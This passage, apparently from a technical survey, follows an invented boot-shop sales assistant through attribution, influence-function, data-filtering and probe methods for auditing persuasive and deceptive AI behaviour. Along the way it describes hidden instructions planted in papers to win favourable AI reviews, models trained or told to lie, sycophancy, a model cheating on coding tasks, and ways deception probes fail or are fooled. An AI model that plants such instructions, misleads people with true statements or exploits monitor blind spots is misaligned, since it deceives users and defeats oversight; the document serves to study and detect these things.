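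Both teams tested their methods on long documents containing planted instructions and on collections of search results containing planted false passages, usually with five planted items per case. The table gives the range over three datasets of each kind, using Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of returned passages that were planted, and times are per output.

| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Seconds | Planted false passages: precision | Seconds |
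|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 | 0.11–0.33 | 1–2 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.75–0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 | 0.71–0.82 | 108–152 |
| LIME | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

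Removing one passage at a time works poorly because the other planted passages still produce the same output. For example, if the instructions mention a sales target three times, a shop owner could delete one mention, see the same reply, and wrongly conclude that the target was irrelevant.

Keeping one passage at a time does nearly as well as TracLLM here with about a hundredth of the computation, because each planted passage was usually enough alone. It fails when the output depends on two passages together. In one such test with GPT-4o-mini, the one-passage method found 14% of the planted instructions, while TracLLM found 95%. A sales target that affects the output only when a customer sounds anxious would be a similar case.

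The tools seem to find text that causes the output, not just text that resembles it. In tests with three planted items, removing the five passages that TracLLM picked cut the planted instructions' success rate from 77–96% to at most 3%. Removing AttnTrace's picks had a similar effect.

The example closest to persuasion is a glowing review of a scientific paper. Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers telling language models to review them positively. In a test of AttnTrace, GPT-4o-mini reviewed one such paper and strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace split the paper's 18,350 words into 100-word passages and, in 36 seconds, ranked the one with the hidden instruction highest. This is a single case, but the tool traced the favourable tone of several paragraphs of free text to a hidden instruction.

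Attribution found the agenda because someone had written it down. It could trace the joke about glue just as well, although the joke's author presumably did not mean to influence a search engine. A successful trace therefore does not show that the writer of a passage meant to influence the model, and it shows even less about the model's own aims. In the review example, the attention weights came from Llama 3.1 because those of GPT-4o-mini are not public. A substitute model can locate an influential passage, but its activations do not show why another model responded as it did.

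These methods also start from an output that someone already considers bad. They return the top five passages whether or not anything is wrong, so a separate detector has to check whether those passages are suspicious. AttnTrace tested this with an existing detector that had flagged every clean long document as malicious. Given only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, the detector flagged 6% of the clean documents but missed up to 21% of the successful planted instructions.

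For the boot shop, traceback would be most useful after a customer complains about "Only two left, don't risk it" and the owner wants to know which line of a supplier's long instructions produced it. The auditor would have to include those instructions in the text that traceback searches, because both papers leave the system prompt out of their analysis. Like other input attribution, traceback would not help if the pressure came from training.

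### Explaining a detector instead of the writer

An auditor can also apply LIME or SHAP to a classifier trained to recognise manipulative messages, but the result is easy to mistake for an explanation of the model that wrote the message. If the auditor gives the classifier the boot reply, LIME might highlight "only two left" as the words that led to the verdict. This shows what the classifier responded to, and the explanation would be the same if a person had written the reply or the shop's software had inserted a fixed banner.

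*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) covers a related use, in which LIME explains a fake-news classifier's prediction about an article. The explanation can help an editor decide whether to trust the classifier. It doesn't show why the author wrote the article, because LIME only tests how the classifier responds to changes in the text.

The confusion matters more when a language model wrote the text, since "the model" could mean either the writer or the detector. An auditor can avoid it by asking which system's output changes when a word is deleted. To test the assistant, the auditor deletes "anxious" from the customer's message and reruns the assistant, while testing the classifier means deleting "only two left" from the finished reply and running the classifier again.

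If the purpose is only to describe the persuasive wording, a classifier with an explanation added afterwards may be unnecessary. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score texts on 15 dimensions drawn from research on persuasion, including evidence, authority, reciprocity, and scarcity and urgency. Word lists and simple rules measure 55 more specific features within these. Most features have a score of

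1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens. Two matches per 100 give a score of about 0.63. Gong and colleagues call the index interpretable by construction, because a reader can trace every score back to particular words and no second method has to estimate what influenced it.

In 289 comparisons, human judges agreed with the index 86% of the time about which of two texts showed more of a given dimension. A simple linear model using the 55 features predicted persuasion less well. It picked the more convincing of two arguments 78% of the time in one dataset and 59% in another, compared with about 50% for guessing. The weights also varied with the subject and the side the argument took, so a high scarcity score does not mean that a message will persuade people.

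The index has other limits. The boot reply has only six words, so a single match for scarcity comes to about 17 per 100 words, which gives that feature almost the maximum score. The index also doesn't check facts or detect what a reply leaves out, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty detecting implicit framing and irony.

The index could still help compare many replies written with the sales target to many written without it. Their average scores for scarcity and urgency would show whether the target increases that kind of language in general, though not why. The auditor also would not have to choose one calmer sentence as the alternative.

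## Tracing persuasive behaviour back to training data

If the boot shop's assistant learned its scarcity line in training, the prompt may not contain a cause that attribution could identify. An auditor with access to the training data could search it for the line's origin. She might find old chats in which salespeople mention low stock to hesitant customers, or pairs of messages like those that trained Tannenbaum's sales agent. The best-known tool for this search is the influence function, which also ranked the training images in the planted-cause tests.

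### What an influence function estimates

Influence functions estimate how much less likely the reply would become if the developer retrained the model without one document. Koh and Liang adapted the method from statistics to neural networks in 2017.

Let L(z) be the loss on a training document z, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all documents. If z gets slightly more weight, that lowest point moves a little. The gradient of the total loss is zero at the lowest point both before and after the move, and this is enough to calculate how far the parameters shift without retraining. Combining the shift with the gradient of the loss on the reply q gives

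influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) give how the two losses respond to a small change in each parameter. With this choice of sign, a positive score predicts that removing z would make the reply less likely. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the score in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the training data constrains the parameters there and one document can hardly change them.

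For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues (2023), the first to use influence functions on large language models, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. When they read the highest-scoring documents, they found that surface features seemed to matter more than meaning.

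Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks also usually break the formula's assumptions. The formula requires the loss to curve upward in every direction around a true minimum, but a network's loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula work but change what it estimates, so the score no longer matches the effect of leaving a document out of training.

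Even an exact leave-one-out result can mislead, because it varies with the randomness of retraining and can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. If a thousand old sales chats all taught the model the scarcity line, removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

### Same topic or same tactic

This example uses invented numbers and a model with only two parameters, one for the topic of a text and one for its sales tactic. The Hessian is the identity matrix, so the loss curves equally in both directions and H⁻¹ drops out of the formula. The gradient for the boot reply is (3, 1), because it depends more on the reply's topic than on its tactic. Document A is an honest description of hiking boots, with gradient (1, 0). Document B is a chat in which someone uses a scarcity line to sell a mattress, with gradient (0, 1).

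- A scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3
- B scores 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The top result is about leather and lining, so an auditor who looked only at it would learn nothing about the pressure. If she replaces the reply's gradient with the tactic direction alone, (0, 1), A scores 0 and B scores 1.

She could also find that direction by subtraction. If a calm reply about the same boots has gradient (3, 0), the difference between the two replies' gradients is (0, 1). Contrastive targets in input attribution use the same idea.

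The Hessian also affects the ranking. If other training data made the loss curve six times as steeply in the topic direction, A's score for the original reply would fall from 3 to 0.5 while B's stayed at 1, so B would rank above A for the same query. In a real model, no parameter is labelled "tactic", so the auditor has to find a direction that represents it.

### Replacing the reply with a trait

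Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the reply with a trait represented by a direction in the model's activations, such as one from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The query is then the gradient of the activation along that direction, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four fine-tuning datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad. Training on narrow data like this can make a model misbehave more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment. An AI judge scored how "evil" or sycophantic each model became. The researchers then ranked the training examples, removed those ranked highest or lowest, retrained the model and scored it again.

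Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions across the datasets and both traits. Removing the training examples it ranked highest weakened the trait, and training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. On the insecure code dataset, the evil score was about 1% after training on all the data and roughly ten times that after training on the selected subset.

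In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to clusters of training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence linked it to clusters about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. For the boot reply, the equivalent would be finding pushy sales chats instead of boot descriptions.

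Kowal and colleagues also tried two cheaper approximations. The simplest, Vector Filter, runs each training example through the model and measures how far its activations point along the trait direction. Projection Difference does the same but subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given anyway. For 1,000 examples, the times were as follows:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
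| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

Vector Filter is about 20 times as fast as the gradient methods, even without counting the time they need to prepare the Hessian. It can do well on ordinary data. Training Qwen2-7B on all of a public collection of human-written conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score, with an evil score of 0.8. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, where the harmful examples do not look evil.

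This failure matters for persuasion because Vector Filter measures what a text resembles rather than how training on it would change a model. A consumer-protection article that quotes "only two left" as a warning might score highly, while a dull log of rewarded sales messages might not, even if training on the log would make a model more persuasive.

The methods also give conflicting results. On three of the four datasets, scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence had a correlation of only 0.37–0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a preferred claim about the data. A supplier could, for example, choose the ranking that made its sales logs look most harmless.

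### How often influential examples have the property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether documents with high attribution scores contain the pattern or fact they supposedly taught the model. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They used four grammatical patterns, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the removed sentences evidently mattered.

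They then calculated influence in three ways. GradSim treats the Hessian as the identity matrix, as in the boot example. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from how the gradients vary together, and K-FAC is closely related to EK-FAC. To focus on the property, they subtracted each document's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on the matching correct sentence.

Among the ten most influential sentences, the share with the property reached 86% for "there are few cars" and similar sentences, but was at most 51% for two other patterns and at most 30% for reflexives. For facts, it was at most 35% with one training corpus and 26% with the other. K-FAC was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest. A keyword search found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other properties.

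Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

A list of influential documents for the boot reply could be just as mixed. It might include stock notices with no pressure in them and sympathetic replies to hesitant customers with no mention of stock, each of which contributed part of the line. An auditor who expected to find the whole tactic in one document could wrongly conclude that the search had failed. The models in this test were small, and the researchers trained each one only once, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial assistant.

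### Deleting the suspects

The practical test of a training-data explanation is to remove the suspected examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour goes away. Rosser and Lee tried this in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) and reported that the behaviours mostly remained. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data, on a sample of 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared afterwards. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using influence functions, probes, other comparisons of activations, and an AI judge that read every example. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

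For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked documents worked no better than removing the same number at random. The behaviour most relevant to the boot shop is telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not weaken this behaviour. Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

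Most of the behaviours also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect that an earlier stage of training had already given the model an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. If so, the behaviours can't be traced to a small set of documents in the fine-tuning data. They used a version of the usual training that needs less compute, so the result might differ at full scale.

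The methods worked better when the cause had been deliberately added to the training data. Training the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones made it give misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the data at random reduced this to 13.9%. Influence functions, the most elaborate method, did only slightly better, and removing the half they picked reduced it to 12.2%. Removing the half the probe picked reduced it to 2.7%, and removing the half picked by the AI judge, which read the documents, reduced it to zero. An auditor who can describe the tactic she is looking for should probably start with the AI judge.

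Deleting training examples might also be too weak a test. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether four open models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the training examples for each model. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

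They found a similar contrast with refusals of harmful requests. OLMo2-7B scored 0.84 on one safety benchmark. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score to 0.83, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.81. Rewriting the answers in the supposedly supportive examples to comply lowered the score to 0.42, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.63.

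Influence functions therefore seem able to find training examples whose answers a developer can rewrite to change a behaviour. That is useful for repairing an assistant, but it isn't evidence that the original examples caused the behaviour, because the rewritten answers teach the model something new.

Tracing becomes harder when a model learns by reinforcement, producing its own replies and being rewarded for some of them. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), Nautiyal used a short warm-up to teach a small model to answer a nonsense word with a particular code, then rewarded it for doing so. In a closely matched set of earlier runs, removing the rewarded replies and retraining made the behaviour 15–35 percentage points less common, while removing random replies had no effect. Nautiyal therefore knew which replies had helped cause the behaviour.

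The attribution methods appeared to find it at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. That ranking mostly picked out the steps at which the model had learned anything at all. When Nautiyal tried to identify individual replies, the results changed from one training run to the next, and even when the same model generated new replies. A shop whose assistant learned from live sales would face the same problem, and the tactic it needed to trace would be much less distinctive than a nonsense code.

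### Where sycophancy enters training

Researchers can trace a behaviour to a stage of training instead of to individual documents. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers most often suspect this last stage, preference training, of causing sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If they are right, models flatter users because training rewarded them for pleasing people. If sycophancy comes from the earlier stages, the models are more likely imitating their training data.

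Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, using three benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

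They also scored the training data, using a method much like Vector Filter. Example answers and preference data leaned toward sycophancy to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers, and the four most sycophantic datasets in every family consisted of example answers. Preference training still pushed toward sycophancy, because the chosen answers in the preference pairs scored higher than the rejected ones.

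Yang and colleagues stress that such scores suggest a cause without proving one. They also point out that other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. A model trained on those answers could therefore copy a habit that another model had learned from reward.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed because they were measuring two different behaviours: deferring to a claim that appears in the prompt next to the question, and giving up an answer when the user objects to it. They tested 13 model versions from five families, at stages from pretraining to release.

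They also separated how strongly a model favours an answer from how much a user's claim shifts it towards another. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 2 in log-odds, and a user's claim adds 3 to the wrong one, so the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 8, the same claim still adds 3 but no longer changes the answer. Counting changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic after this training.

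On this measure, deference to claims comes from pretraining. Models with only pretraining already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of being wrong. In ten comparisons of this kind, repeated across models and datasets, the difference had the same direction in the pretrained and released versions 196 times out of 200.

Giving in to objections mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every later version gave them up more often. Preference training reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 family, where fine-tuning on example answers had produced the model that gave in most, but in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage.

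The two studies still conflict on how pretrained models respond to objections. In Yang and colleagues' test, pretrained models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time, more than the same models did after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used increasingly strong objections with justifications and citations, and had an AI judge free-text answers, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read a single-letter answer. Pretrained models often ramble in conversation, so Yao and colleagues' shorter test is probably more reliable for them. Neither study measured whether models push users toward something new, as the boot assistant does.

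Whichever training stage matters most, the cause may be too spread out to remove. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues (2026), who found sycophancy so widespread in preference data that filtering it out with probes meant discarding much of the data.

### Searching for the words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a leading commercial model, describes a much simpler method that had some success in investigating the model's bad behaviour during coding tasks. Researchers cut off transcripts of misbehaviour just before the bad action and had both the pretrained and the finished model continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and took unrequested actions more often than the pretrained model, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

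The researchers first tried to link the changes to particular features inside the model, but this was hard, partly because a feature's effect could change during training. In some cases, they found the source by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. Anthropic took this as a sign that some of the behaviour came from training examples that had rewarded something very similar, rather than from a more general internal mechanism.

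Searching the training data for "only two left" would take an auditor of the boot assistant minutes, so it is a sensible first step. A match would not prove that the document influenced the output, because the assistant might have used the phrase without training on that document. The search would also miss persuasion that relies on leaving information out, and any tactic with no fixed wording.

### From the origin of a tactic to its purpose

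Tracing the scarcity line to old chat logs would not show whether the assistant is trying to sell something. The assistant may be repeating a pattern without regard to whether it leads to a sale. But the people in the logs were trying to sell, and a model that predicts their messages well may have learned to represent that goal.

If the line came from training pairs that favoured whatever advanced a sale, the assistant learned the habit partly because it helped to sell. The assistant may still not have used the line on this customer for that reason. The same pairs could teach a model either to mention stock whenever someone hesitates or to estimate what will work on each customer, and the pairs don't determine which it learns.

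Influence functions have an advantage over SHAP here. They use the model's parameters, so two assistants that always write the same replies can still have different scores. But the result is a list of training documents, and the same sales chats might well be at the top for both assistants.

The origin of the tactic is better evidence about the people who trained the assistant. If the company rewarded messages for advancing sales, it chose that criterion, even if it never asked for pressure. But it might not have known about the line if the assistant picked it up from a few chats in a huge collection.

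Training data can also make Ward and colleagues' test of intent more convincing. The auditor needs to settle the sale in ways that were absent from the assistant's training, and she can identify these by checking the sales logs.

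## Probes that read persuasion and deception from activations

If the boot shop's assistant uses the scarcity line to get a sale, its activations should reflect that aim while it is writing, and a probe is the simplest way to check. It is hard, though, to work out what a successful probe has detected.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose an auditor wants a probe for sales pressure. She collects pushy replies and matching calm ones, runs them through the model, and saves the activations at one layer. She then looks for a direction that separates the two groups. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two usual ways of finding one. The simpler way is to take the difference of means:

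θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for the pushy replies and μ⁻ is the average for the calm ones. The score of a new activation h is θ · h, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The other way is logistic regression, which adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b until

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is as close as possible to 1 for the pushy replies and to 0 for the calm ones.

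A probe can score each token separately. To score a whole reply or turn, the auditor can average over its tokens or use only the last one. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging worked best for deception. The last token worked best for sycophancy, because the sycophantic and candid replies in their data differed mainly in the final word. The best layer also varied, from layer 12 of 32 for deception to layer 19 for sycophancy.

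A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two groups of examples, which may not be what the auditor had in mind. In a hypothetical model with only two activations, one tracks pressure and the other tracks talk of stock levels. The pushy training replies all mention stock and average (2, 3), while the calm ones never do and average (0, 0). The probe's direction is the difference of means, (2, 3), and a reply's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction. "We have two left, and more arrive tomorrow" has activations (0, 3) and scores 9. "Don't risk it" has activations (2, 0) and scores only 4, so the probe ranks an honest stock notice above actual pressure. If the calm training replies had all mentioned stock too, their average would have been (0, 3) and the direction (2, 0), so the stock notice would have scored 0 and "Don't risk it" 4.

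### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud and colleagues' probes for persuasive success and strategy come closest to the boot shop's problem. The researchers generated training conversations with GPT-4o, ran them through Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded its activations at layer 26. They also trained probes for five personality traits of the person being persuaded.

The researchers tested the probes on two collections of dialogues. In DailyPersuasion, where GPT models play both sides, the success probe reached a perfect AUROC by the second-last turn. In PersuasionForGood, people try to persuade others to donate to charity over about 20 turns. The probe did best there on turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would donate. These dialogues mostly ended in success, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to add unsuccessful examples, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

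The timing of these peaks suggests the success probe mostly detects how the other person responds. In one failed conversation, its score dropped sharply when the person refused to donate and rose again at "Have a nice day!" In the boot shop, it would presumably give a high score once the customer wrote "OK, I'll take them", whatever the assistant had been trying to do.

The strategy probe is applied to the persuader's side of the conversation, but there were no reliable labels to test it against. When GPT-4 and a human annotator labelled the strategies in PersuasionForGood, their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore compared the probe's overall mix of strategies with that of another model, GPT-4.1 Nano. On most turns, the probe was closer to GPT-4.1 Nano than Llama was when asked directly. This comparison only measures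 agreement with another model, on a task where GPT-4 and the human annotator often disagreed. For personality, no method was consistently best.

Llama read these dialogues but didn't write them. The researchers used them for convenience. They expect the probes to be most useful on a model that is itself persuading someone, but they didn't test this.

There seems to be no published probe trained on manipulation itself. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check replies for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and guilt. This judge model flagged cues in 30.3% of replies when the model writing the replies was explicitly steered toward manipulation, and in 8.8% when the steering was less explicit. Someone could train a probe on those labels, but it would learn to reproduce the judge model's assessment of the wording.

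### Probes for deception

Deception has had much more attention. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, published the best-known probe in 2025. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and inserted the same true fact as its answer in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They trained a logistic regression on the activations at layer 22 of 80, leaving out the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe could not use whether the statement turned out to be true. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their activations had to come from the instruction.

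The model wrote the replies in the main tests but not the training statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, and 0.964 on scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. These are good results for a probe trained on factual statements, though *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* notes that the insider-trading test had only 80 honest and 91 deceptive dialogues. The probe also flagged some completely honest replies.

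Bajwa and Poesio's similar probes for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. The best one scored 0.992 on the AI Liar test, where the honest and deceptive examples differ only in the situation described in the system prompt. No probe scored above 0.706 on the role-playing scenarios, where only the answers differ. The training data, like AI Liar, varies the situation rather than the answer, so the probes may have learned to recognise a deceptive situation better than a deceptive answer. The researchers also suggest that model size explains part of the gap.

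Natarajan and colleagues studied what affects the performance of deception probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

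They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a test in which models lie under pressure about facts they know. On that test, the AUROC was 0.374 with the original instructions, which is worse than guessing, and 0.697 with the best alternative.

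The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe based on its test results. But the choice was not just luck. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new examples they generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds, though it was among the top three probes for only eight.

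### Intent or obedience?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that pairs of instructions capture the intent to deceive. They argue that changing the facts made little difference because it changes only the content, while changing the instructions changes the kind of intent. But a probe that detected an unusual role, or disobedience, could show the same pattern. The instruction is the only thing that differs between the honest and deceptive training examples, so it would probably dominate the results whatever the probe had learned.

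One of their own examples points to this problem. The system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and emphasise safety, even if that meant leaving things out. When a customer asked about known software faults, the model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag truthful answers when the role calls for a lie. The boot assistant has a similar role, so the probe might also flag an honest answer about tomorrow's delivery.

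von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They collected 8,916 answers from three models to factual questions. The models answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could tell true from false by recognising the role. The researchers then placed both answers after the role's prompt, which removed that clue.

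They also built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one follows it. For example, the model has to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means the probe ranked true answers as more honest than false ones. The probes in the top two rows come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

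| Training examples | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the role's prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: true and false statements, some with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

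The middle column is not an entirely fair test of a probe for intent, because a model that denies the Earth is round while playing a flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues agree that such answers are not clear examples of deception, but they count them as lies because the answers contradict what the model normally says and would mislead a user either way.

The results of the brackets test are harder to dismiss. Every earlier probe scored below chance on it, except one that tended to score answers the wrong way round elsewhere. These probes seem to have learned to associate obedience with honesty, and the two usually do go together in a model trained to be honest. In the boot shop example, such a probe could rate a pushy reply as more honest because the reply followed the shop's instructions.

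When a probe is trained on data where the model always gives the prescribed answer, truth and the prescribed answer coincide. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that more testing on similar data cannot show which of the two the probe detects. Researchers therefore need test cases where they disagree.

The new probe passed because its training data included such cases. It detects whether a statement is true, which is useful for catching lies, but it does not detect intent.

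### Why detecting one kind of lie doesn't mean detecting another

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested whether the kind of lie used to train a probe affects how well it detects deception. The researchers trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The kind of lie affected the results, but none was consistently best. At the earlier of two layers, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting a model's false claims about itself, such as claiming to be human, and training on omissions worked best when models denied having dangerous knowledge. Training on all three kinds together was never best. The researchers tried only two layers for this comparison and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

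On the denials of dangerous knowledge, most probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19. Scores that far below 0.5 mean the probes consistently rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. The activations did contain the information needed to tell them apart, because a probe trained on part of this dataset scored about 0.95 on the rest. The probes trained on other lies had learned a direction that ranked these answers in reverse.

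Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.606–0.874 on three other tests, two about insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on each test's own data scored 0.869–0.950. Restricting the role-play probe to 8–15 well-chosen directions closed most of the gap, but choosing those directions required labelled examples of the deception being tested for. Asking a language model to pick the directions from descriptions helped a lot on one test and only a little on another.

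Probes look less promising for an assistant that learned its tactics in training. *Did you lie*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), compared detectors on 31 models told to lie and 13 trained to lie. Detection improved with model capability among the models told to lie, but every detector based on activations did much worse on the models trained to lie. A probe that works when a shop instructs its assistant to lie could therefore fail on an assistant that learned to lie from sales chats.

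The labels are also a more basic problem. To test a probe for strategic deception, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. A model that gives a false answer may be playing a role, following an instruction or making a mistake. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest adds that the lies in such tests often involve facts that a judge can check without understanding anyone's goals. A judge can't check a boot customer's fear of missing out that way.

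### Manipulation by true statements

In the boot reply, "only two left" may be true, and "don't risk it" is advice, which is neither true nor false. A lie detector may therefore have no false statement to detect, even if the assistant chose every word to mislead.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates the problem with an American court case. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but hid that he had held accounts of his own.

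Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that was misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what industry Broadcom operates in was that it originally manufactured LEDs. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times when told to deceive without lying, Llama 3.1 8B did so 67 times, and Mistral 7B did so 22 times. Berger concedes that the models may just have picked an option that fit the instruction, without any strategy.

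Berger then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and ran all the answers past them. The ranges cover the three models.

| Probe's training data | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on their own | 79–84% | 47–57% | 18–28% |
| Statements as answers to questions | 65–84% | 64–83% | 5–19% |

Putting the training statements into a dialogue helped, even though they were still just true or false. Berger suggests that these probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness. They may instead have reacted to answers that didn't fit the question. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. A probe that detects evasive answers would probably miss "Only two left" as a reply to someone who asks whether she can wait, because that reply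 does fit the question.

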